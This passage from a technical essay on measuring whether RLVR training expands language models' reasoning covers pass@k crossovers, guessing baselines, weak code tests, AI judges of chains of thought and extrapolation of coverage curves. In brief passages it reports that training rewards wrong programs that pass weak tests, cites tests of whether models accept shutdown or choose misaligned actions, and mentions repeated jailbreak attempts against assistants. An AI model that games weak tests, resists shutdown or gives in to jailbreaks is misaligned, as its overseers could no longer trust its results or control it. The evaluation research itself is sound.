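
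RLVR narrows the range of answers that models give. In every comparison that Wu and colleagues made across five mathematics benchmarks, the RLVR model's final answers had lower entropy than those of the model it started from. On AIME 2024, for example, the answer entropy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, fell from 2.37 to 1.12 nats after RLVR. The starting model therefore makes more varied guesses, and it would gain more from luck at large k even if both models could solve the same problems. These results don't show that luck explains the crossover, but a crossover on short numeric answers doesn't rule luck out.

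### Programs are much harder to guess

The best reply is that the crossover also appears on programming problems, where guessing should be nearly useless. Yue and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the program passed every test. They argue that this is "nearly impossible to achieve by guesswork", so pass@k on these problems should reflect real ability.

They tested two pairs of models. The first pair was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and a version of it trained with RLVR on 12,000 programming problems. They tested these on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. The second pair, tested only on LiveCodeBench, was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and DeepCoder-14B, which other researchers had trained from it. The curves crossed, as they had in mathematics. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems,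 the 7B starting model solved 23 and its RLVR version solved 20. Both solved 19 of the same problems.

One starting model had been through instruction tuning and the other had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so neither was a base model. The coding results are therefore evidence that RLVR doesn't extend coverage beyond that of the model it starts from, but they don't show whether the ability came from pretraining.

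Other papers report different results on the same kind of problem. *AceReason-Nemotron* sampled its 7-billion-parameter model 1,024 times per problem on LiveCodeBench v6, chosen because correct programs are hard to guess. The trained model stayed about 10% ahead of its starting model at every k. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) started from a stronger model, and on each of two LiveCodeBench sets the trained model still solved more than ten problems that the starting model had failed in 128 attempts.

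But when Wu and colleagues tested the first of these pairs with 2,048 samples, the lead had disappeared. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

| Trained model | v5, starting model | v5, trained model | v6, starting model | v6, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 46.4 | 43.0 | 43.5 | 42.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 62.8 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 62.6 |

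The gap for AceReason-Nemotron-7B on v6 is a single problem out of 131. The starting model is unlikely to have made up a 10% deficit just by going from 1,024 to 2,048 samples. Both teams used the same temperature, top-p and length limit, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the choice of problems or the way each team ran the tests. For now, the coding evidence supports little or no gain in coverage at large k more than a clear loss.

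### How far weak tests undo the reply

The argument from programming depends on the tests. If a wrong program can pass them, taking more samples makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a wrong program that passes. False passes alone would give it 12% coverage at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024, the same as guessing AIME answers at random.

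Some test suites are weak enough to pass by guessing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that the original MBPP has three tests per problem and HumanEval averages 7.7. If a function must return true or false, a program that returns an arbitrary value for each input passes three tests one time in eight, and eight tests one time in 256. With eight tests, guessing gives 39% coverage at k = 128. With 100 independent tests, a single program's chance of passing is below 1 in 10^30. Yue and colleagues used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests, so such guessing is unlikely to explain their results there.

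A different issue with LiveCodeBench is that wrong programs can pass its tests because they are nearly right. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't fully fix this. If tests tend to miss the same errors, n tests are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between them. With ρ = 0.2, an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only five. Ma and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs caught by randomly generated inputs leveled off below 100%. But more thorough tests catch more errors. In *OJBench* (2025), another set of contest problems, every model's score fell as the number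 of tests grew.

False acceptances matter most at large k. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs that had passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests on the extended ones. Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a larger share of passing programs that were wrong. Problems that need many attempts also tend to be harder, and the programs that finally pass on them are more likely to be wrong. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

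Tests that accept wrong programs could make a crossover look larger than it is. The starting model is weaker on a single attempt and overtakes at large k by adding problems it rarely solves, and those rare successes are the most likely to be false. However, RLVR could push in the other direction, because it rewards any program that passes, including a wrong one. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports that the training set for DeepCoder, one of the models in Yue and colleagues' coding comparison, contained problems whose tests accepted incorrect programs. When the AceReason-Nemotron team mixed data like this into its own training, accuracy on better-tested problems suddenly dropped midway through. A model trained on weak tests may therefore also gain false acceptances, and we can't tell which curve gains more without retesting the programs.

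There is also evidence that code that passes its tests is usually correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had experienced Python programmers check 100 model-written fixes that had passed their tests, and concluded that passing was a reliable sign of correctness. But fixing a program that mostly works is easier than writing a new one, and the study didn't test what happens over hundreds of attempts at a problem the model nearly always fails.

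On balance, weak tests make the coding results less convincing, but the results still can't be explained by guessing. Writing a program that fails only on a rare case, or is too slow only for large inputs, still requires most of the solution, whereas a model can guess a correct integer between 0 and 999 without solving any of the problem. The practical remedy is to rerun the passing programs on a second, stronger set of tests when a model solved a problem only once or twice. If 40% of passing programs for hard problems are wrong, a single passing program is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. Ten are stronger evidence, but not ten times stronger, because a gap in the tests may let the same mistake through each time.

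### Yes/no and multiple-choice tests

Tests of behavior often have the fewest possible answers. The model may have to say whether it would accept being shut down, or choose between two actions. With two options, random guessing will produce the behavior at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from their visual math benchmarks, and anyone making a coverage claim should do the same.

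Standards written for a single attempt are too lenient when a model gets many attempts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a rubric for rating how guessable a benchmark is, which counts an expected pass rate from guessing of less than 10% as a minimal problem. That is sensible for one attempt, but a guesser with a 9% chance of passing a task on each attempt has a 95% chance of passing it at least once in 32 attempts.

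Multiple-choice questions can still be informative if we measure how often the model gives an answer. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about a 1 in 10 million chance of getting a five-option question right ten times out of ten. The chance of getting it right at least once in the same ten attempts is 89%, so only the first result would be surprising from a guesser.

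A behavior's rate is naturally compared with the rate from random choice. In the two-option scenarios of *Alignment Pretraining*, random choice would pick the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary base model's average of 45% is close to that, though a model that always misbehaved in 45% of the scenarios and never in the rest would get the same score. The model pretrained with extra documents scored 9%, far below chance. If those rates held in every scenario, the ordinary model would choose the misaligned action at least once in five samples 95% of the time, and the other model 38% of the time. With 50 samples, the figure would be above 99% for both models and for random choice.

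## Check that a hit is the behavior and not a lucky answer

A guessing baseline estimates how many hits could be luck, but finding out how many were requires reading the responses. On mathematics problems, automatic grading usually checks only the final answer and ignores the chain of thought. If the claim is that a base model can reason through a problem, a right answer after faulty reasoning is not an instance of the behavior, and counting it inflates the rate.

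### Splitting the hit rate in two

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the per-sample rate as the sum of a sound part and a lucky part:

p = p_c·α + (1 − p_c)·β.

Here p_c is the probability that a response's chain of thought is correct, meaning logically accurate and complete. The final answer is right with probability α if the chain is correct and β if the chain is flawed.

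Suppose a model never reasons correctly on some problem, so p_c is 0 and p equals β. If β is 0.001, the same as for random guessing on AIME, the model has a 64% chance of at least one right answer in 1,024 samples. On a pass@1,024 curve, the model appears to solve most problems of this kind.

Lucky answers matter most on the hardest problems. Suppose correct reasoning gives the right answer with probability α = 0.9, and flawed reasoning does with probability β = 0.001. If the model reasons correctly in 1% of attempts, about 90% of its hits come from correct reasoning. If it reasons correctly once in 10,000 attempts, only 8% do. In the second case, pass@1,024 is 67%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,024 attempts is a hit with correct reasoning is only 9%. The crossover depends on rare hits like these, so they are the most important to read.

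β also differs between problems. A flawed chain may contain enough correct work to narrow the answer down to a few candidates, which raises β well above the rate for blind guessing. It may also lead to the same wrong answer nearly every time, which brings β close to zero. No general value of β can therefore replace an inspection of the actual hits.

### Reading the hits by hand

Yona and colleagues found flaws in nine of ten Pythia-12B responses that reached the correct answer. In one of the nine problems, Josh and Mike cycle toward each other from 13 miles apart. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four-fifths of Mike's speed, and the task is to find how far Mike rides. The response states without explanation that Josh rode 2 · 5 = 10 miles, sets up the equation 10 = 4x and concludes that x = 5. The equation actually gives 2.5, but 5 miles happens to be the right answer. Ten responses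 are a small sample, so the true share of flawed responses among Pythia's correct answers could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Stronger models did much better when Yue and colleagues read their responses. For each model, the team took the problems it solved at least once but on fewer than 5% of attempts. They read every response with a right answer and counted the problems that had at least one correct chain of thought:

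| Problems | Starting model | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, without the guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The AIME24 count for the starting model leaves out a seventh problem, where skipped steps made the reasoning hard to judge. The starting models for GSM8K and AIME24 were base models, but the one for visual mathematics had already been instruction-tuned.

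Yona and colleagues counted responses, whereas Yue and colleagues counted problems, and a problem passes if just one response is sound. With 128 samples per GSM8K problem, a success rate below 5% means at most six hits. Yue and colleagues found a sound response for 24 of 25 problems, which is good evidence that luck explains little of the coverage there. With 1,024 samples per AIME24 problem, the same rate allows up to 51 hits, and a problem would pass even if 50 of them were lucky. Five of six AIME24 problems passed, which is also compatible with a true share of passing problems anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

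One of the two AIME24 responses that Yue and colleagues print as correct reaches the right answer despite two arithmetic errors. The problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four things, the number who own exactly two, and the number who own exactly three, and asks how many own all four. The response ends with the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer still comes out as 73. Whether to accept this response depends on whether the reader requires every step to be correct or only wants to know if the model found the method.

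Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, checked a larger set of hits and got a far worse result. Deng trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, with reinforcement learning while showing it wrong solutions to unrelated problems. The study then compared the trained model with three others: Mathstral-7B itself, the small model that wrote the wrong solutions, and a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each model answered 90 AIME problems 4,096 times. (Mathstral-7B has its own chat format, so it is not a base model in the sense used here.)

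Deng examined 239 hits that made one model look more capable than another. The trained model produced 174 of them, on 25 problems that at least one comparison model never solved, and the comparison models produced the other 65, on eight problems that the trained model never solved. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, graded each response separately. They agreed on 228, and Deng settled the rest with another run of Claude and some manual review. In 231 cases (96.7%), including all 65 from the comparison models, the reasoning had a flaw that the answer depended on.

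The 65 lucky hits came from about 98,000 samples, or roughly one in 1,500, so a β near 0.001 is realistic for models of this size on AIME. One of these problems asks for the probability that two players each collect at least two coins before a third player gets any. Mathstral-7B gave the right answer six times in 4,096 attempts, for a pass@1,024 of 87.5%, while the trained model scored zero. In the response that Deng prints, the model adds 1/9 + 1/18 + 1/18 and gets 7/18 instead of 2/9. The reasoning in the other five hits was also flawed. Anyone who looked only at pass@1,024 would conclude that training had destroyed an ability, though none of the samples shows that the ability existed.

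Luck inflated the trained model's score too. It got the right answer to one AIME 2026 problem 74 times, while Mathstral-7B never did, but only five of the 74 solutions were sound. The problem asks how many divisors of a large number leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The correct argument uses two conditions on whether certain sums of exponents are odd or even, each of which halves the count. A response can reverse the conditions and still get the right total, which may be why so many flawed solutions had the right answer.

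The 96.7% figure doesn't apply to AIME hits in general, because Deng selected problems that some models solved and others never did, and most hits on such problems are rare ones. These problems also decide a comparison of coverage, so they are the right ones to inspect first. For Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, reading the hits on the four AIME24 problems that only the base model solved would reveal more about the difference between the models than reading hundreds of responses to problems both can solve.

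### A metric that counts only sound hits

Wen and colleagues built the distinction into a metric, CoT-Pass@K, which is the probability that at least one of K responses has both a right answer and a correct chain of thought, averaged over problems. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that a sample counts as a success only if it meets both conditions. In the earlier example, 2 of 10 samples passed and pass@3 was 0.53. If only one of those two samples has a correct chain of thought, CoT-Pass@3 is 0.30.

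The team compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with an RLVR recipe called DAPO. At 1,024 samples per problem, the two models produce more than 120,000 responses to two years of AIME problems, too many for people to read. Wen and colleagues therefore used an AI judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a larger DeepSeek model. They prompted it to check each solution step by step for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, then answer yes or no.

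Because the judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same chain, they ran it three times on each one and reported results under three voting rules. The any-correct rule accepts a chain if at least one verdict is yes, the majority-correct rule requires at least two, and the all-correct rule requires all three. They also checked verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

When Wen and colleagues counted only answers, the base model caught up with the RLVR model and even overtook it as K grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, a competition held after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, a set of easier competition problems, because the base model already produced sound solutions within a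 few attempts. On Minerva, the RLVR model did not improve. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while the DAPO training data consisted of math problems with whole-number answers.

The flawed solutions they print show several ways to reach a right answer. One problem concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The base model's response wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square but still gets the right answer, 480. In another problem, each corner of an octagon is randomly red or blue, and the question is how likely it is that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The response counts 20, 40 and 46 suitable colorings with two, three and four blue corners, but the true numbers are 28, 56 and 22. The total is still right because the errors of −8, −16 and +24 cancel.

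Such a neat cancellation might be chance, but the answer may also have been in the model's training text. In a third example, the response sets up a calculation about a tetrahedron, never carries it out and then states the correct answer, 104. β therefore covers memorized answers as well as guesses, and a guessing baseline can't estimate how often answers are memorized. The AIME 2025 result is the more convincing of the two because the base model could not have memorized those answers in pretraining.

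The study's main weakness is that it relies on one judge and one pair of models. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) uses tasks whose solutions a program can check, so it doesn't need a judge. In one, the model has to schedule as many activities as possible. The number of activities is at most 16, so when only that number is graded, the base model's pass@k quickly rises to nearly 100%. When the model also had to list exactly the right activities, the base model scored 14% at k = 256 and the RLVR model scored 64%. This supports Wen and colleagues' view that grading only the final answer can hide a real improvement. But on a second task, finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, the RLVR models still did poorly compared with the base model when they had to give the exact sequence. Training that rewarded only the answer had also made the model drop its chain of thought.

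### Does rewarding answers reward reasoning?

Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why RLVR should increase the share of sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives the response's advantage, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. For a large group, the expected advantage is

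(1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ for a correct chain, and −p_c(α − β)/σ for a flawed one.

As long as α is greater than β, correct chains have a positive expected advantage and flawed chains a negative one, so p_c should rise.

The argument only works if groups are large enough to contain some correct chains. If p_c is 0.0001, a group of 16 responses has about a 0.16% chance of containing one. If β is 0.001, the same group has about a 1.6% chance of containing a lucky answer, so most of the rewards would go to flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect chains when a bias in the base model happens to produce right answers.

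They repeated the DAPO recipe on Qwen2.5-32B and had the judge score responses throughout training. The share of right answers with correct reasoning chains rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that models can solve many of the tasks in ReasoningGym, a collection of reasoning problems, without any chain of thought. RLVR can then improve accuracy without shaping the written reasoning, which may only justify an answer the model would have given anyway. In the formula, α and β are nearly equal on such tasks, so the reward barely distinguishes a correct chain from a flawed one. The finding also complicates the use of CoT-Pass@K, because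 a flawed chain doesn't always mean the model guessed. The model may have computed the answer without writing down the steps.

### One sound solution or many

The results of Yue and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the two teams agree on the answer counts and differ over which hits should count. Yue and colleagues also tested DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME24. It started nearly 30% ahead of its base model, but the base model overtook it at large k. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they scored only the answers, but the trained model stayed ahead when they also required correct chains of thought.

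The hand checks by Yue and colleagues are consistent with that gap, because they looked for at least one sound solution per problem, while CoT-Pass@K depends on how often sound solutions appear. Suppose a base model gives a sound, correct response to some problem with probability 0.0005, and its RLVR version does so with probability 0.02. CoT-Pass@1,024 is then 40% for the base model and practically 100% for the RLVR model. With 5,000 samples, the base model has a 92% chance of producing at least one sound solution for a human reader to find. In this example, the base model can solve the problem, and RLVR makes sound solutions 40 times as common.

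The two teams applied different standards as well. Under the judge's instructions, a calculation error or a missing step counts as a flaw, so the response about the town's residents would fail if the judge detected its two cancelling errors. The readers in the hand check accepted that response as correct. The hand checks on AIME24 also involved 7-billion-parameter models, while Wen and colleagues tested 32-billion-parameter models.

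### How the prompt changes the count

The rate of sound reasoning also depends on the prompt. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that can write out a long chain of thought before it answers. A "no-think" prompt template suppresses the chain of thought by inserting an empty thinking section. They trained the model with GRPO for 100 steps under the no-think template, then tested it under both the no-think and thinking templates. Qwen3-0.6B had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment concerns what reinforcement learning adds to a post-trained model.

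To find hard problems, they drew 64 no-think samples per problem from the original model and kept 50 problems that it missed every time. They then drew 192 new samples per problem and had a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judge the reasoning by majority vote. The table gives the percentage of the 50 problems solved at least once:

| Model | Template | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
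| Before reinforcement learning | No-think | 48% | 16% |
| Before reinforcement learning | Thinking | 60% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | No-think | 64% | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | Thinking | 66% | 60% |

Under the no-think template, reinforcement learning raised CoT-Pass@192 by 36 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 to 52. That resembles the gap Wen and colleagues found. But letting the original model think raised its score by 34 points without any training. When both models could think, the trained one led by 10 points, with an interval from 0 to 20. It solved six problems the original missed and missed one the original solved. A separate copy trained with the thinking template led by only two points.

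An analysis of the model's weights supports the same conclusion. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of a model's responses. Lin and colleagues estimated six directions in which the original model was especially sensitive, using its own responses and no information about which were right. They split the weight change from training into the part along those directions and the remainder. The part along the six directions, applied alone, gave a CoT-Pass@192 of 56%, and the remainder alone gave 20%. On a wider set of difficult problems, the first part also increased the average response length from 762 to 4,004 tokens. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain in sound coverage came from releasing a behavior that the prompt had suppressed.

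Training still improved the model in other ways. On the wider set of problems, with thinking allowed, it raised the single-attempt success rate from 61% to 69% and reduced the share of responses cut off by the length limit from 9.6% to 1.6%.

The 34-point estimate of the template's effect is probably somewhat too high. Lin and colleagues chose the 50 problems because the original model had failed them under the no-think template, which puts that condition at a disadvantage even on new samples. They also allowed 16,384 tokens with thinking and 8,192 without, but the extra length explains little of the effect, since discarding the thinking responses longer than 8,192 tokens only lowers the original model's score from 50% to 46%. The coverage results come from a single training run of a very small model, and the margins of error are wide with only 50 problems.

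Lin and colleagues say their results reconcile Yue and colleagues with Wen and colleagues in their own setting. The same explanation may not hold for Wen and colleagues' models, because Qwen2.5 doesn't have separate thinking and no-think modes. But Wen and colleagues used the prompt from DAPO's training for both models, and it may have suited the RLVR model better. Before concluding that a base model rarely reasons soundly, a researcher should try several prompts and report the best one.

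A judge can also penalize a model for short answers. Lin and colleagues tested their judge on 150 correct answers to easy problems in each condition. It accepted 81% of the original model's responses without thinking and 96% of those with thinking, and some of the rejected answers may have been sound but short. This bias is unlikely to explain the main result. When the researchers required all three verdicts to agree, the original model's score fell from 16% to 10% without thinking and stayed at 50% with thinking.

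### Sound reasoning and judge errors at large K

CoT-Pass@K excludes lucky answers, but it has the same limitation as pass@k when the number of samples is unbounded. Any model sampled without truncation gives a correct solution nonzero probability, so "the base model would eventually reason correctly" is another existence claim, even with a perfect judge. A model that produces a sound solution once in a million attempts has a CoT-Pass@K of about 0.1% at 1,024 samples and nearly 100% at ten million. Dragoi and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a minimum share of successful responses.

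Real judges also make mistakes, and those mistakes accumulate. Let e be the probability that the judge accepts a flawed chain with a right answer, and r the probability that it rejects a sound one. The judge then accepts a response with probability

p_c·α·(1 − r) + (1 − p_c)·β·e.

If the model never reasons correctly on a problem, β is 0.001, and the judge accepts 5% of flawed chains, then each sample has a 1 in 20,000 chance of counting as a sound solution. Lucky answers alone then give a CoT-Pass@K of 5% at K = 1,024 and 99% at K = 100,000.

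Wen and colleagues point out that requiring several verdicts to agree reduces false acceptances exponentially if the errors are independent. The table applies their three voting rules to the same example:

| Rule | Flawed chains accepted | CoT-Pass@1,024 from luck alone | CoT-Pass@100,000 from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| Any of three | 14% | 14% | about 100% |
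| Majority of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 52% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model reads the same text with the same instructions each time. If it misses a flaw once, it will probably miss it again. If the same 5% of flawed chains pass every time, the all-correct rule still accepts that 5%. The rule's real false acceptance rate lies between that and the 0.01% in the table, and measuring it requires a test on solutions with known errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) sets up such a test by corrupting either the reasoning or the final answer of a solution.

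The same audit applied Wen and colleagues' judge prompt and voting rules to five mathematics benchmarks in three languages. The average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 from one generation of models to the next. CoT-Pass@k made a difference for the original Qwen2.5 base model, but it adds little for models that already answer most problems correctly. The scores also depended on the token limits and on how the audit handled truncated verdicts, so a comparison between two models should hold those settings fixed.

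False acceptances probably don't explain Wen and colleagues' result on AIME. At K = 1,024 they would add only a few points on problems a model can't solve, and the base model would probably gain more from them because it has more flawed hits. False rejections are a greater concern, because a judge that treats missing steps as errors may reject more of the base model's short solutions.

Comparisons at very large K depend on rare hits, and even an accurate judge can be wrong about too many of them. In Deng's set of 239 right answers, 231 had flawed reasoning and eight were valid or nearly so. A judge that accepted 5% of the flawed ones would let through about 12, so most of the solutions it accepted would be flawed. When a model has only a few hits on a problem, a person who knows the mathematics should read each one.

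## Measure the rate and limit what is read from it

After checking every hit, a researcher has a count, such as one sound solution in 1,024 samples. If the samples are independent and the settings stay fixed, the researcher can use the count to estimate a range for the per-sample rate p. That range is wide for rare behaviors, so p in this example could be much higher or lower than 1 in 1,024.

### Zero hits and one hit

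All n samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. The bound is 2.3% after 128 straight failures and 0.29% after 1,024. For any n, p could still be zero, but no finite number of failures shows that it is. A model with a rate of 0.29% would have a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in its next 1,024 samples.

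When there are some hits, the standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The 95% interval excludes a value of p if, at that value, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of a count at least as low, is less than 2.5%.

| Hits in 1,024 samples | Observed rate | 95% range for p | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.29% | no limit |
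| 1 | 0.10% | 0.0025% to 0.54% | 220 |
| 10 | 0.98% | 0.47% to 1.8% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 9.8% | 8% to 12% | 1.5 |

Coverage counts a problem with zero hits as unsolved and a problem with one hit as solved, but one extra hit is weak evidence of a higher p. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem gets no hits in 1,024 samples 36% of the time and exactly one hit 37% of the time. Two runs of the same model can therefore easily differ on whether the problem counts as solved.

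Short runs are worse. After eight failures the upper bound is still 31%. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 121 cases in which a model trained by reinforcement learning solved a physics problem that its starting model had missed eight times out of eight. With 56 more samples, the starting model solved 87 of them. Another 22 disappeared when Yang regenerated the responses, and nine came down to the form of the answer. Only three held up as real differences in physics. (The starting models already wrote long chains of thought, so they were not base models.)

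### The curve ends at the last sample

The pass@k estimator uses k-sample subsets of a batch of n samples, so it is undefined for k above n. Any statement about what a model would do "eventually" is therefore an extrapolation.

The pass@k estimate is also noisiest at k = n, the largest k it can cover, because the only subset is then the whole batch and each problem scores either 0 or 1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of one problem's estimate as p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,024, the standard deviation is 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.48 at k = n. The curves of base models and RLVR models tend to cross toward this noisy end. A smooth pass@k curve doesn't show that the estimates are precise, because every point on it comes from the same counts.

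### Exponential for each problem, a power law for the average

On a single problem, the failure rate (1 − p)^k falls exponentially with the number of samples, k. With p = 1%, every 69 extra samples halve it. But Brown and colleagues found that average results over many problems often follow a power law, in which the shortfall from full coverage shrinks in proportion to k^−b for a constant b. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that halving an exponential failure rate takes a fixed number of extra samples, while halving a power-law failure rate means multiplying the total by 2^(1/b). If b is 0.5, each halving quadruples the total.

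Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the exponentials add up to a power law. As k grows, the model soon solves the easier problems, and the remaining failures come from problems with ever smaller p. If there are enough of these, the average falls slowly even though every problem's own failure rate falls exponentially. For example, if the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

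∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C·p^(b−1), then −log(pass@k) approaches C·Γ(b)·k^−b, where Γ is the gamma function. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law at large k implies that the density of very hard problems has this form.

They checked the explanation on Pythia models answering 128 MATH problems and on several assistants facing 159 harmful prompts, with repeated attempts to get past the assistants' refusals (jailbreaks). On individual problems and prompts, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts. For one assistant, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Every prompt succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of prompts with very low success rates.

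So an average curve can keep rising smoothly without giving any information about a particular unsolved problem. The average success rate is also a poor guide, as the next example shows.

### Two sets of problems with the same curve

Two hypothetical sets each contain 100 problems. In both, 25 problems have a per-sample rate of 10%, 25 have 1% and 25 have 0.1%. The last 25 have a rate of one in a million in set A and one in a billion in set B.

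| Samples per problem | Coverage of set A | Coverage of set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| 1,000 | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.8% | 75.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 100.0% | 75.2% |

The true curves differ by at most 0.03 points up to 1,000 samples. A researcher who drew 1,000 samples per problem would have about a 97.5% chance of seeing no hits on any of the last 25 problems of set A, so the data would almost never distinguish the two sets.

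Extending the coverage curve by eye gives too high an estimate for both sets. Between 10 and 1,000 samples, coverage rises by about 23 points for each tenfold increase, which suggests about 88% at 10,000, but both sets reach only about 75%. Estimating from the average success rate is worse. A problem with the average rate of 2.8% would have a 94% chance of being solved within 100 samples, more than twice the true coverage.

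Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that if problems are random draws from a larger pool, the pooled counts from n samples per problem do not in general determine pass@k for k above n, however many problems there are. For example, let p be the probability that one sample solves a given problem. With one sample per problem, a set where every problem has p = 0.5 has the same expected success rate as a set where half the problems have p = 1 and half have p = 0. But pass@2 is 75% for the first set and 50% for the second. In general, pass@k depends on the average of (1 − p)^k, which contains powers of p up to p^k, while counts out of n samples determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n.

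Singh and Singh construct two sets whose counts match exactly at 64 samples per problem. The failure rate falls as 1/(k + 1) forever in one set and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

They also measured how much this matters in practice, using 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had released for two instruction-tuned models. For each benchmark, they calculated every value of the failure rate at k = 1,000 that would be consistent with the counts from 16 or 64 samples:

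| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 samples, from the full data | Range consistent with 16 samples | Range consistent with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

The ranges for 64 samples are narrow enough that a modest extrapolation can work. But they are calculated as if the supply of problems were unlimited, so they leave out ordinary sampling error. For about 130 MATH problems with 16 samples each, a deliberately cautious 95% interval for the 8-billion-parameter model runs from almost zero to 42%.

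On CodeContests, the estimated share of unsolved problems depends on how zero hits are treated. The model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems. Treating its success rate on those 87 as exactly zero gives 71.3% unsolved at k = 1,000. Assigning each of them a rate of about 0.005%, a common statistical convention, gives 67.8%. The data aren't enough to tell which treatment is right.

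### Forecasts from small budgets

The simplest forecast fits a straight line to the pass@k curve on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points are not independent, that some are much noisier than others, and that a power law may appear only at larger k than the data cover. On real data these fits sometimes predicted coverage above 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the problems' success rates and calculate the curve from it. They treat the rate of a problem with no hits as lying somewhere between zero and 1/n. On synthetic data with a known power law, the relative error of their exponent estimate was about a tenth of that from the straight-line fit. Kazdan and colleagues later found that this method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, because its bins put too much weight on tiny rates.

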